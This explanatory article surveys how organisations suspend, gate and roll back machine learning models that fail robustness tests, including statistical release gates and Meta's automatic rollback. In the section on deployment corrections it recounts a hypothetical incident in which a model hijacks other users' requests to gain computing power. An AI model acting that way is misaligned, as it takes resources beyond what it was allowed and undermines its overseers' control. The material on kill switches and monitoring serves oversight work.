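# Switching off machine learning models when they fail robustness tests: governance and failure modes

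## What it means to switch off a model after a failed test

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use these models to score borrowers, hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse, and software companies use them to rank, filter and write text. A model that did well on its developers' data can still do badly on a blurred photograph, an input an attacker has altered, or customers whose habits have changed since the data was collected. A robustness test measures how much a model's performance falls under conditions like these.

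Some organisations refuse to release a model that fails a robustness test, or stop using it if it is already deployed. This is often the cautious choice, but test results can be wrong, and a person or another system has to do the model's work while it is off. Whether switching the model off does more good than harm depends at least as much on that replacement as on the test.

### What the tests measure

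*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024) quotes the ISO/IEC definition of robustness as "the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance ..." No model meets that standard, and nobody could test for it. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives a definition that an engineer can check, in which a model is robust if a stated range of changes to its inputs does not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. Someone has to choose the range and the tolerance to suit the model's use. A model that supports clinical decisions is allowed a much smaller drop in performance than a spam filter.

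The simplest test is input corruption, in which the tester degrades the data in ways that resemble ordinary faults and runs the model again. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe tools from Confiance.ai, a French research programme, that blur images to imitate a shaking camera and delete pixels or whole lines to imitate a broken sensor. In an adversarial attack, the tester looks for the change most likely to fool the model. This change may be invisible to a person, as in Ben Braiek and Khomh's example of noise that leads a model to label moles as malignant tumours.

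A model can survive both and still fail because of distribution shift, a change between the data that developers built it on and the data it now receives. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems that look alike because either can raise the error rate. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, so what the model learned is no longer true. In data corruption, an upstream fault garbles the inputs while the relation itself still holds. Retraining on recent data may fix the errors caused by drift, but if the data is corrupted, retraining fits the model to the corrupted inputs.

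Stress scenarios test a whole operation under bad conditions. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) cite power grid planners, who simulate one failure, allow the prescribed corrections, and then simulate a second failure. They propose the same kind of test for hospital systems that assign beds or schedule operating rooms, with a surge of patients arriving while several resources are short.

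The easiest way to turn a test into a number is the robustness score that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe:

robustness score = accuracy on perturbed data ÷ accuracy on clean data

Suppose a robustness test scores an image classifier by dividing its accuracy on perturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones. A classifier that gets 92% of clean images right gets 87.4% with blur (a score of 0.95), 82.8% with sensor noise (0.90) and 46% under an adversarial attack (0.50). The average score is 0.78, so the model passes if the pass mark is an average of 0.75, even though an attacker can halve its accuracy. The score also doesn't reflect how accurate the model is on clean images. A classifier that drops from 60% to 57% scores 0.95, while one that drops from 95% to 85.5% scores 0.90 despite being more accurate on both sets of images. A usable test therefore also needs a minimum clean accuracy, and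 usually a separate pass mark for each kind of perturbation.

### From the test to the switch

A test score can't determine whether a model passes until someone sets a threshold. The Confiance.ai process described by Awadid and Robert starts with a requirement that states the largest deviation from normal behaviour the organisation will tolerate at a given intensity of perturbation. The engineer perturbs the test data, runs the model and compares the deviation with the limit. The model passes if the deviation is at or under the limit. If it is far over, the engineer reports the failure and stops. If it is only slightly over, the engineer may lower the intensity until the model passes, which shows the range within which the model is dependable.

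Retesting a failed model with a weaker perturbation is good engineering, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to switch the model off. If the weaker perturbation becomes the new requirement without acknowledgement, the model passes without having changed. An organisation that ties a consequence to the test has to fix the perturbation's intensity beforehand. It also has to decide how to treat scores so close to the limit that chance in a finite test set could have put them on either side.

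The trigger is the rule that links the threshold to an action. It may apply after one failure or only after several in a row. Suspension stops the use of the model, temporarily or permanently. A fallback, which may be an earlier version, a simpler rule or a person, takes over. Reinstatement ends the suspension on stated conditions, and designers tend to give it too little thought. A kill switch is a mechanism that stops a model immediately, whether a rule or a person activates it.

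A release gate blocks a new version of a model from deployment unless it passes stated tests. Nobody depends on the new version yet and the old one stays in use, so a false alarm (a failed test for a model that was fit for use) mostly causes delay. Suspension interrupts downstream use, meaning every decision, product or system that relies on the model's output, so it becomes more disruptive as that use grows. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an incident response framework for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, describes two early withdrawals. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. The framework warns that companies may become less willing to withdraw a model once other products depend on it.

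A canary release, in which a new version first serves a small share of real traffic, falls between the gate and the suspension of an established model. Sadeghian and colleagues built one into a complete pipeline for live models and published all its rules. Their system monitors predictions for drift. It retrains the model only if a detector has flagged a change, at least 70% of the correct answers for the training period have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has flagged a change but either of the other conditions isn't met, the system sends an alert and leaves the current model running. A retrained model gets 20% of traffic, then all of it, while the old model stays in reserve. The system returns to the old model if the new one does worse by a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, if the incoming data look corrupt, or if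 the correct answers arrive too late to judge the new model.

When the system can retrain after a rollback depends on the cause. If the cause was corrupt data, the system forbids all retraining until the inputs have been clean for 200 consecutive data points or a long waiting period runs out. If the cause was poor model quality, the wait is shorter, and an emergency rule lifts it when accuracy collapses while the data are clean and enough correct answers are available. A single waiting period long enough to outlast corruption would also stop the system from responding to real drift that came soon afterwards.

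Delayed outcomes limit any chain of this kind. Checks on the inputs can run immediately, but accuracy can't be measured until the outcomes are known, and a lender may wait months to learn who defaulted. In this design, with a lag of 800 data points, the full cycle from the onset of drift to a new model in service takes about 6,400 data points.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the system on 13 data streams, scoring it by correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for a retrain was no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream with subtle corruption, the case that rollback was meant for, the system rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs but scored below plain retraining in all 30. It beat all three alternatives (plain retraining, periodic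 retraining and doing nothing) on only four streams, and only when the penalty for a retrain was at least about 40 to 240 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. These experiments weighted every error equally, so they provide little evidence about settings where one wrong output can kill someone, which is where the argument for a switch is strongest. They do give reason not to assume that a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks in routine use.

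### Who or what decides

The switch can work in three basic ways. Under automatic suspension, a failed test stops the model and no one can override it. Under automatic suspension with override, the model stops, but an authorised person may restore it by a recorded decision. Under an alert, the model keeps running until a person decides to stop it. The last two designs both leave the final decision to a person, but they differ in whether the model runs while that person decides, and in whether the person must later justify restarting the model or stopping it.

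The simplest argument for an automatic rule is speed. *Deployment Corrections* gives the example of a filter that blocks text on how to design a new pathogen. A reviewer who reads the text a minute later is too late, because the user already has it. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically on abnormal readings for the same reason.

The other argument for fixing the threshold before launch concerns incentives. A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue during the outage and may lose customers to a competitor, perhaps a less careful one. The developer feels these losses immediately, whereas the harm from leaving the model on is often uncertain and falls on other people. Fixing the threshold in advance lets the organisation decide before it knows which customers will complain. But if a manager can raise the threshold on the day the model fails, the rule serves only as an alert and doesn't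 ensure that the model is switched off.

The argument against automation is that tests err in both directions. If the threshold for acting on a result is too low, an automatic rule withdraws sound models. In an alert system, the same threshold produces false alarms, and staff who have seen fifty of them dismiss the next one. A threshold that is too high lets more unfit models pass. Dai and colleagues treat the threshold as a trade-off among missed detections, false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload, and they want a log of the state, trigger, action and reason each time the system escalates. An automatic rule also needs a manual trigger beside it, because no threshold covers a failure that nobody foresaw. *Deployment Corrections* suggests that several people might hold such a trigger, modelled on the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

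Suspending a model can also cause harm. The same framework warns that a full shutdown can break the applications customers have built on the model, and that in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. This risk is the strongest reason to keep a person involved in the decision. It is also a reason to prepare customers for a shutdown in advance, so that it does less harm.

Practitioners seem to lean towards alerts and repairs. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners what should happen when conditions change and a live model deviates from normal behaviour. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 21 chose retraining, 17 system alerts, 16 more monitoring and 10 replacement of the model. One wrote in that the team should undo the change if possible. The sample is small and came largely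 through online networks, so the proportions mean little. The answers about detection may matter more, because an automatic switch cannot act on a failure that no monitoring tool detects. User feedback was a way to find out that a model had gone wrong for 19 respondents, and monitoring tools were for 16. Silent failure, in which a model gives wrong results without any error message, was among the main problems for 19.

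### Short of switching off, and what takes over

Most of these objections weaken if there are options between on and off. *Deployment Corrections* lists limits on who may use a model, how often, for what purposes, and what the model can do (whether it may act on its own, for example), followed by full shutdown. It recommends a low threshold for gentle measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. Dai and colleagues instead tighten restrictions as the problem persists. A breach narrows the actions open to the system, repeated breaches switch it to a conservative policy, and in a sustained high-risk state a person must authorise each commitment. Sending the model less traffic, as in a canary release, limits exposure while evidence accumulates.

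*Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical scenario that combines an automatic rule with a human decision. In the middle of the night, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. Once unsatisfactory responses exceed a 3% limit, the rule cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. This gives analysts time to study the remaining traffic, and they conclude that someone has hacked the service. Senior managers are asleep, so the head of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down completely, using authority the company granted in advance. Partial measures can also disrupt customers. For example, if a developer reduces the amount of text a model can take in, every application that sends longer text stops working.

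A fallback is part of what Bayram and Ahmed call resilience, a system's ability to recover from failure, which they distinguish from robustness. Dai and colleagues insist that a fallback is "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". In their supply chain example, a base-stock rule replaces a learned ordering policy and orders enough to bring inventory back to a fixed level. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes a simpler fallback. When the algorithm that chose among health interventions failed, the system picked one at random, with equal probability for each. Random selection is generally a poor way to choose a treatment, but here the programme already offered every option, and researchers could reconstruct what had happened afterwards. Without a defined fallback, according to the paper, staff may handle failures through ad hoc decisions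 that nobody records.

An earlier version of the model is the obvious fallback, but it is risky to use unchecked because it may share the defect. In the scenario of the unrelated answers, investigators find that the model had hijacked other users' requests to gain computing power, and the developer refuses to restore older versions until it has checked them for the same tendency. Drift may also have degraded the old model as badly as the new one, so Sadeghian and colleagues compare a candidate model with a crude guess as well as with its predecessor. For safety-critical customers, *Deployment Corrections* proposes that the developer and the customer agree on a backup in advance and write it into the contract. It also proposes a very high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with outside testers involved and a check that the repair has not created new faults.

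Banks had to settle many of these questions long before the present wave of machine learning. Model risk management is the set of policies, roles and checks that an organisation, usually a bank, uses to control harm from wrong or misused models. United States supervisors codified the discipline in 2011. The bank keeps a list of its models, gives each one an owner, has people who did not build the model examine it, and then approves it for particular uses, sometimes with conditions. A failed test is evidence about which uses to permit, and the bank may respond by restricting the model, adding a margin of caution to its output, ordering a repair or withdrawing it. Unlike a bare threshold, this process provides a named person who must answer for the decision and a record of why they made it.

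### When a failed test justifies suspension

Suppose an organisation uses 1,000 models, 20 of which have degraded so far that they are unfit. Its robustness test catches 90% of the unfit models and wrongly fails 5% of the fit ones.

| | Fail the test | Pass the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit models | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Fit models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

If the organisation suspends every model that fails, it suspends 67, of which only 18 (27%) are unfit. The other 49 are false alarms. They outnumber the correct suspensions because fit models are so common that even a 5% error rate among them produces many failures. Two unfit models pass and stay in use.

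Whether 27% is good enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a model which failed the test is unfit. Let C be the cost of suspending a fit model, including the disruption and any extra errors that the fallback makes. Let H be the harm that the organisation avoids by suspending an unfit model, after subtracting the fallback's own errors. Suspension brings an expected benefit of p × H and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worth doing when

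p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + H).

With p at 18/67, switching off every model that fails the test is justified only if H is more than 49/18 (about 2.7) times C. Switching them all off can therefore be justified even when most of them are fit, provided that an unfit model does enough damage.

Whether an organisation should suspend a model can depend on the fallback that replaces it. If suspending a fit model costs $10,000 (C), leaving an unfit one running does $40,000 of harm, and the fallback's errors in its place would cost $5,000, then suspending the unfit model prevents a net $35,000 of harm (H). H is 3.5 times C, so the organisation should suspend. If the fallback's errors would cost $20,000, H falls to $20,000. C also rises, because a worse fallback does more harm when it replaces a fit model. The ratio drops below 2, and suspension is no longer worthwhile. The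 same calculation is usually more favourable for a release gate, because its C is often little more than the cost of a delay.

More evidence changes p. Suppose the organisation retests the 67 models that failed, using a second test with the same error rates but with errors independent of the first test's. About 16 of the 18 unfit models fail again, along with only two or three of the 49 fit ones. For models that fail both tests, p is about 87%, so suspension is worthwhile even if H is a fifth of C. Independent errors are hard to achieve, though, because fit models that fail on faulty test data will fail again if the second test uses the same data.

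Graded responses are useful while the organisation waits for a second test. Suppose that H is only twice C, and that limiting the model to low-stakes uses avoids half of H and incurs a fifth of C. In units of C, full suspension after one failure has an expected value of 0.27 × 2 − 0.73 × 1, or about −0.19. The limit has an expected value of 0.27 × 1 − 0.73 × 0.2, or about +0.12, so the organisation should restrict the model and test it again. If H were ten times C, full suspension would have a clearly higher expected value than the limit, and waiting for the second result before suspending the model would be a serious mistake.

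In practice an organisation has to estimate these numbers. It rarely knows how many of its models have degraded, and p depends heavily on that. Deciding whose losses to count is harder. A company bears C itself, as lost revenue and angry customers, while much of H may fall on patients, borrowers or strangers who never chose the model. If the company counts only its own share of H, it will leave some models running that it should stop, even though it is following the rule.

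## A release gate with statistical guarantees: ease.ml/ci

The calculation above took the test's error rates as given. An organisation that builds a release gate can instead decide how often the gate may be wrong, then work out how many test examples that requires. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents software for doing this. In continuous integration, programmers submit ("commit") their changes to a shared store of code at least once a day, and each commit sets off a standard series of tests. ease.ml/ci does the same for models. But a model's accuracy on a few thousand test examples is only an estimate of its accuracy on all the data those examples came from, so a model may pass or fail by chance.

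### Writing the pass condition

Whoever sets up the gate writes a condition on three quantities: the accuracy of the new model, the accuracy of the old one, and the share of predictions on which the two differ. One of the paper's examples amounts to this:

new accuracy − old accuracy > 0.02 ± 0.01, reliability 0.9999, 32 steps

The new model has to beat the old one by two percentage points. The error tolerance, ±0.01, is how far the measured difference may stray from the true one. A reliability of 0.9999 means that the probability of exceeding this tolerance is at most 0.0001. The 32 steps are the number of versions the user wants to judge on one test set.

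The system uses this to calculate how many test examples it needs, then asks the user for them. Renggli and colleagues built the calculator because even experienced engineers at large technology companies often had no idea how big a test set should be. The system also counts how often developers have used the test set and sends an alarm when it is used up. The developers may then use the old examples in their development work. Renggli and colleagues distinguish the team that supplies the test set from the team that builds the models, although in practice they may be the same people.

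### True, false or unknown

A simpler example is the condition that accuracy must exceed 0.80 ± 0.02. The condition is true if the measured accuracy is above 0.82 and false if it is below 0.78. In between, the true accuracy could be on either side of 0.80, so the result is unknown.

The gate must still pass or fail the model when the result is "unknown", so the user chooses beforehand which it will do. The "false-positive free" mode counts "unknown" as a fail, and the "false-negative free" mode counts it as a pass. A false positive here means passing a model that should have failed, so the first (strict) mode protects against misses and the second (lenient) mode protects against false alarms.

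Each mode reduces one kind of error by allowing more of the other. With a test set of 8,635 examples, the strict mode fails a model with a true accuracy of 81% about 99 times in 100, even though the model is fit for release, because its measured accuracy must exceed 82% to pass. The lenient mode passes a model with a true accuracy of 79% about 99 times in 100, even though the model is unfit. A larger test set allows a smaller tolerance, which narrows the range of true accuracies where these errors are likely but never eliminates it.

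Blocking a new version usually does little more than delay it, so the cost rule in the previous section tends to favour the strict mode. Renggli and colleagues recommend that mode for conditions that require an improvement, but they found that users mostly wanted the lenient mode for conditions that set a minimum accuracy or limit how many predictions may change. The lenient mode is a reasonable defence against somebody committing a broken model by accident, but a poor one against a fragile model that falls slightly short, which is the case a robustness gate is meant to catch.

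### How many examples the guarantee needs

Score each test example 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. The measured accuracy is the average of n such scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often an average of independent scores between 0 and 1 can exceed its true value by e or more:

probability of overestimating by e or more ≤ exp(−2ne²)

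The user wants this probability to be no greater than d. Setting exp(−2ne²) equal to d and taking logarithms gives 2ne² = ln(1/d), and therefore

n = ln(1/d) / (2e²)

For a tolerance of two percentage points (e = 0.02) and a failure probability of one in a thousand (d = 0.001), ln(1/d) is 6.908 and 2e² is 0.0008, so n is 8,635. This one-sided guarantee suits a strict gate, which lets an unfit model through only when the test overestimates its accuracy. Guarding against underestimates as well would replace 1/d with 2/d and raise n to 9,502.

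In this formula, halving the tolerance to one point quadruples the test set to 34,539 examples, whereas making the failure probability ten times smaller adds only 2,878.

### Why reusing a test set costs so much

The formula covers one model, chosen without reference to the test examples. A team that tests 32 versions has 32 chances of getting a misleading result by luck. If no version depends on the results of earlier tests, the team can divide the failure probability equally, giving each version d/32. This keeps the chance of any error at or below d and increases the required test set to 12,967 examples.

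This argument fails once developers learn the results. Suppose a developer makes a series of small changes that neither help nor harm the model. Some will happen to gain a few correct answers on this test set. The gate passes those, the developer builds on them, and after enough rounds the measured accuracy has risen while the true accuracy is unchanged. This happens even though the developer never sees a test example or tries to game the test.

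Renggli and colleagues deal with this by counting every version that the developer might have built. Imagine that before testing starts the developer writes out a complete plan, with a first version, a second version to build if the first passes, a different second version to build if it fails, and so on. Nothing in the plan depends on the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each version in it. But the plan forks at every result, and over 32 rounds it comes to about 2³² versions, or 4.3 billion. The developer will only ever build 32 of these, but the test results determine which 32, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Each version therefore gets a failure probability of d/2³²:

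n = (ln(1/d) + 32 × ln 2) / (2e²) = 36,361

| How the team uses the test set (e = 0.02, d = 0.001) | Versions the guarantee must cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 | 8,635 |
| 32 versions, developers learn nothing | 32 | 12,967 |
| Up to 32 versions, new test set after the first pass | 32 | 12,967 per set |
| 32 versions, each result guides the next | about 4.3 billion | 36,361 |
| A fresh test set for each of 32 versions | 32 | 414,944 in total |

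Reusing a test set requires it to be nearly three times as large, but this still takes far fewer examples than collecting a new set each time. Each further version adds 866 examples, because the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible versions.

ease.ml/ci offers a compromise, shown in the third row of the table. It reports every failure to developers but retires the test set after the first pass. Until then, the only possible history is an unbroken run of failures, so no extra examples are needed to account for forking. This works well for a gate that models seldom pass, such as one that demands a ten-point improvement. A team whose models pass every week would need 12,967 new examples each time.

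The low figure in the second row applies to a mode that is hardly a release gate, because ease.ml/ci accepts every commit and emails the verdict to somebody outside the development team. Blocking a version would reveal the result to the developers, so an organisation that wants a real gate should plan for the compromise or the full 36,361.

It is less clear how often ordinary teams need this much protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. Accuracy did fall when researchers collected fresh test sets for well-known image benchmarks, but according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones, which suggests that reuse was not the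 main cause of the fall. This is only partly reassuring for a gate with a fixed pass mark, because a model that scores 81% on the old test set and 77% on a new one has failed an 80% requirement, whatever the cause. The extra examples in the calculation protect only against the effects of reuse.

The risk is greater when software does the development, because it can try far more versions than a person and respond to every result. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds to a program that classifies forest cover. They used a fixed set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples to decide which changes to keep, and a separate set of 50,000 to check whether those changes were real improvements. Under the competing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their own gate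 accepted no false improvements, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitor's. The experiment demonstrates the problem, but it used one dataset and a small language model, so the 20.7% rate should not be expected elsewhere.

Like ease.ml/ci, their gate reveals only the decision, but it counts fewer possible histories. A rejected change leaves the current system as it was, so only the timing of the acceptances matters. With one candidate per round and three acceptances in the first 31 rounds, there are 4,495 possible histories instead of about 2.1 billion. However, the gate requires stronger evidence as rounds and acceptances accumulate, so it may reject small but real improvements late in the process. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar count to size the test sets for a gate on coding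 agents.

### Cutting the labelling bill

Someone has to label every test example. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 versions reasonable, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds a label. The conditions that teams care about most need many more, because the difference between two accuracies is harder to estimate than a single accuracy. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a reliability of 0.9999 and 32 versions with feedback, the basic method needs 641,684 examples.

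The system needs fewer examples mainly because a new version usually agrees with the old one on most inputs. When both give the same prediction, the example adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. If the condition also limits changed predictions to 10%, at least 90% of the scores are zero and their average fluctuates much less. Bennett's inequality accounts for this smaller variation and reduces the requirement to about 67,000 examples, or 29,000 if developers get no feedback. The system can check the 10% limit without labels by running both models and comparing their predictions.

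Examples on which the old and new models agree also don't need labels. Renggli and colleagues calculate that a commit which changes 10% of predictions then needs 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds each. That figure covers a single commit and doesn't allow for reusing the test set. Testing 32 versions with feedback requires 67,000 examples, so labelling a tenth of them for the first commit would mean 6,700 labels, which is still manageable. Together, the two savings give the reduction of up to two orders of magnitude that the paper claims for some conditions.

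Renggli and colleagues tested the system by replaying eight models that a team had submitted to a 2019 competition on recognising emotions in messages. The organisers had since published 5,509 labelled test items. For a tolerance of two points and a reliability of 0.998, Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 items without feedback and about 58,000 with it. But no two submissions differed on more than 10% of predictions, and using this limit made the 5,509 items enough for two gates without feedback, one strict and one lenient. For a third gate, with feedback, the items were enough only if the tolerance was widened to 2.2 points.

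All three gates left the seventh model in service, although the developer would have wanted the eighth. Accuracy on the test items supported keeping the seventh. This example shows that the arithmetic can fit a real project's budget, but eight models from one team are too few to show how often such a gate makes mistakes.

### From accuracy to robust accuracy

The same formula works for robust accuracy, the share of perturbed test examples that a model gets right. The tester blurs every image at the agreed intensity and scores each answer 1 or 0 as before, and 8,635 images again give a tolerance of two points. If blur, sensor noise and an adversarial attack each have their own pass mark, the tester divides the failure probability by three, which raises the number of images needed to 10,008. The same 10,008 images can be used for all three tests.

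When developers reuse a test set, reporting the result of each test separately requires many more images. For 32 versions of a model, a gate that returns only an overall pass or fail needs 37,734 images. If the gate also tells developers which of the three tests the model failed, each round has eight possible results instead of two, and the requirement rises to 93,186 images. But developers need that detail to repair the model. Allouah and Duchi prove a related result for benchmarks that rank models on several criteria. In the worst case, the test set has to grow exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a ceiling set by the number of submissions.

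ease.ml/ci's conditions don't allow division, so the robustness score from the previous section, perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, has to be rewritten. A score above 0.90 is equivalent to perturbed accuracy − 0.9 × clean accuracy > 0, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to that form. Each image now contributes a value between −0.9 and 1, instead of between 0 and 1. The wider range multiplies the basic requirement by 1.9², to 31,172 images for a tolerance of two points on the difference.

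Testers also should not count a thousand photographs at nine levels of blur as 9,000 independent examples, because a photograph that is hard to classify at one level is probably hard at the next.

A large enough test set protects only against bad luck in drawing the examples. The guarantee covers only the data the test set was drawn from, perturbed in the ways the tester chose. If customers change, or a camera develops a fault that nobody simulated, the model can stop meeting the requirement while its test result stays the same. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect drift, and they describe monitoring as the reverse problem, in which the model stays fixed and the test sets change over time. Adversarial attacks are worse because attackers look for whatever the test left out, so a model shown with 99.9% reliability to withstand last year's attack may still fail against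 this year's.

### When the same system gives different results

ease.ml/ci was designed for models that give one answer to each input. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, may succeed on one run and fail on the next with exactly the same instructions. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a release gate for agents that runs each test scenario many times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. The scenario passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive otherwise. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs is inconclusive after 50 runs, when the interval starts at about 79%, and still inconclusive after 100. It passes after 200.

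The gate then has three outcomes, while ease.ml/ci has two. It deploys the agent if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's tools and possible paths. It blocks the agent if any scenario fails. If results are inconclusive or coverage is too low, it refers the agent to a person for manual review. This is better than automatically passing or failing every unclear case, provided that somebody does the review. Release pipelines treat the software's code for manual review as a failure by default, but a team can change it to a warning. If the team then ignores the warnings, the gate lets unclear cases through without review, as the lenient gate does.

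Running an agent hundreds of times is expensive, so Bhardwaj stops testing as soon as the evidence is clear and recommends at most 30 runs per scenario in routine use. He considers 30 runs enough to detect a drop of 15 percentage points or more, but that is too few to certify a high success rate. Under the interval rule, 30 successes in 30 runs give a lower limit of about 89%, so even a perfect record would be inconclusive against a 90% threshold.

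The evidence that the gate works is thin. The report covers 7,605 runs with five language models and three kinds of task. In the experiment comparing test methods, early stopping cut the average from 100 runs to 22. But every agent succeeded on every run, so the experiment didn't test whether the gate catches a decline in success. The headline result is that a "fingerprint" of an agent's behaviour detected changes 86% of the time when pass/fail tests detected none. Those changes did not affect success, so a gate that blocked releases because of them might mostly raise false alarms. The claimed cost saving of 100% comes from analysing stored records of past runs, which a new version doesn't yet have. The single-author report did not examine agents under attack, and tests with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation.

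Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* how misleading a few hundred runs can be. They asked whether to deploy an add-on that takes over a simulated robot arm when it stalls and hands back control after a short correction. They ran the same starting scene with and without the add-on, then ran the unaided robot again as a placebo. On a task with a hammer, 63.5% of the attempts that failed without the add-on succeeded with it, but 43.2% succeeded when the unaided robot tried again. The add-on still raised the overall success rate on this task by 13.5 percentage points over 972 paired runs. They detected no benefit on the other three tasks.

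They also tested a shorter check that a team could run before deployment, using 324 paired runs. Let b be the robot's success rate without the add-on, r the share of its failures that the add-on rescues, and s the share of its successes that the add-on spoils. The net gain is r(1 − b) − sb, which is positive when r/s is greater than b/(1 − b). On a task that involved rotating a QR code, r/s was 1.31 after 324 pairs and had to exceed 1.72, so the add-on failed the check. After 972 pairs, r/s was 1.61 and had to exceed 1.55, so the add-on passed. The estimated gain was then 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to 4.2. The check should have returned "unknown" both times, but it can't because it only compares two ratios.

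The study covers one robot policy on four simulated tasks, and the check evaluates the add-on, not whether the robot is fit for release. One finding shows a risk for any gate that relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Sheng and colleagues repeated the same 324 hammer runs in eleven rounds with identical code, and the unaided robot's success rate varied by 14.5 points across rounds. If the runs had been independent, chance would have produced a range of about 9 points. The 324 runs came from only 108 starting scenes, each used three times, which explains some of the excess. The researchers could not explain the rest.

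## Automatic blocking and rollback at Meta and Uber

A gate like ease.ml/ci evaluates a model on a test set before anyone uses it. Some large companies also evaluate a new version during a canary release, while few users depend on it, and withdraw it automatically if the measurements look bad. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system for this, the Service Health Checker. The system handles software releases in general, including machine learning services, the website, messaging and data storage, so the paper is evidence about large-scale automatic blocking rather than about testing models.

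Meta checks changes this late because some faults appear only under real traffic. In October 2021, a routine configuration change made all of the company's services unreachable for six hours.

### How Meta checks a new version

A change usually runs first in a test environment that receives copies of real traffic, although simple services may skip this step. Meta then installs it in phases, beginning with a few machines or a small region. Each phase includes a wait for problems to appear, and the next starts only if the health checks pass. Facebook's *Conveyor* (2021), an account of the company's deployment tool, gives examples of a phase that updates 5% of a service and a wait of one hour.

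A health check consists of a measurement, a threshold and a rule about which phases it applies to. Every service starts with default checks on processor and memory use, crashes and errors. The team that owns the service can add checks on other measurements, such as the delay in reaching another service or the cost of each request. In one of KL and colleagues' examples, a service must keep processor and memory use below 90% and can fail on no more than 1% of requests.

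That 1% is a static threshold, a fixed limit on the measurement. A comparison threshold instead limits the gap between machines running the new version and similar machines still running the old one. Facebook calculates the gap as

relative change = (new value − old value) ÷ old value

If the old version fails on 0.5% of requests and the new one on 0.6%, the new version is within a static limit of 1% but fails a comparison threshold of 10%, because its error rate is 20% higher. If a surge in traffic pushes both versions to 1.2%, both exceed the static limit even though the new version isn't at fault, while the comparison correctly finds no difference. In an earlier account of the same checks, Meta reported that comparison thresholds catch far more of the changes that make a service worse than static limits do, and need less maintenance.

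Comparisons need plenty of traffic, for the same reason that ease.ml/ci needs large test sets. A sound new version with a true error rate of 0.5% should produce about 50 errors in 10,000 requests, but chance alone will push the count more than 10% above that in over a fifth of releases. With a million requests, this would almost never happen. Owners can therefore exclude a check from the smallest phases, but a real fault then reaches more machines before the check can find it. Comparisons also need machines that still run the old version, and none remain once the release is complete.

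If a check fails, most of Meta's release pipelines automatically return to the previous version, while others pause and call the engineer on duty. Rollback is easy because the old version is still running on most machines and the system reverses only the part of the release that has already gone out. That keeps C small in the cost rule from the first section. According to Facebook, many of its services can also tolerate a brief, partial failure. A trading firm that can lose millions in minutes cannot tolerate such a failure.

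Because a change to one service can damage others whose owners don't know about it, Meta has extended its checks to some downstream services. It uses past data to find services that affect one another and runs their checks too. It is also working on check results that show by how much and how widely a threshold was exceeded, so that a pipeline could respond less drastically to a narrow failure on a few machines than to a large one across a region.

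### Who sets the thresholds and who can skip them

Service owners formally set the thresholds, but most never change the default check, so the central team that writes the defaults in practice decides for much of the company. KL and colleagues say they took too long to recognise this. Improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual owners write better checks.

KL and colleagues call the system a "mandatory gate" for every code and configuration change that enters production. Facebook's 2021 account makes it sound less strict. Service owners could skip a health check, a waiting period or a whole phase, and could start a release from the command line outside the usual schedule. Facebook allowed this partly because a team may need to install a security patch or repair a broken service at once, and partly because some checks were unreliable. A team could set a failed check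 to pause the release, then investigate and skip the check if it looked "flaky".

Even when every change must go through a gate, an owner may be able to override the result. It is unclear from the 2026 paper whether owners can still do this, and neither account reports how often they did. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a failed check usually stops a release or just delays it by a few minutes.

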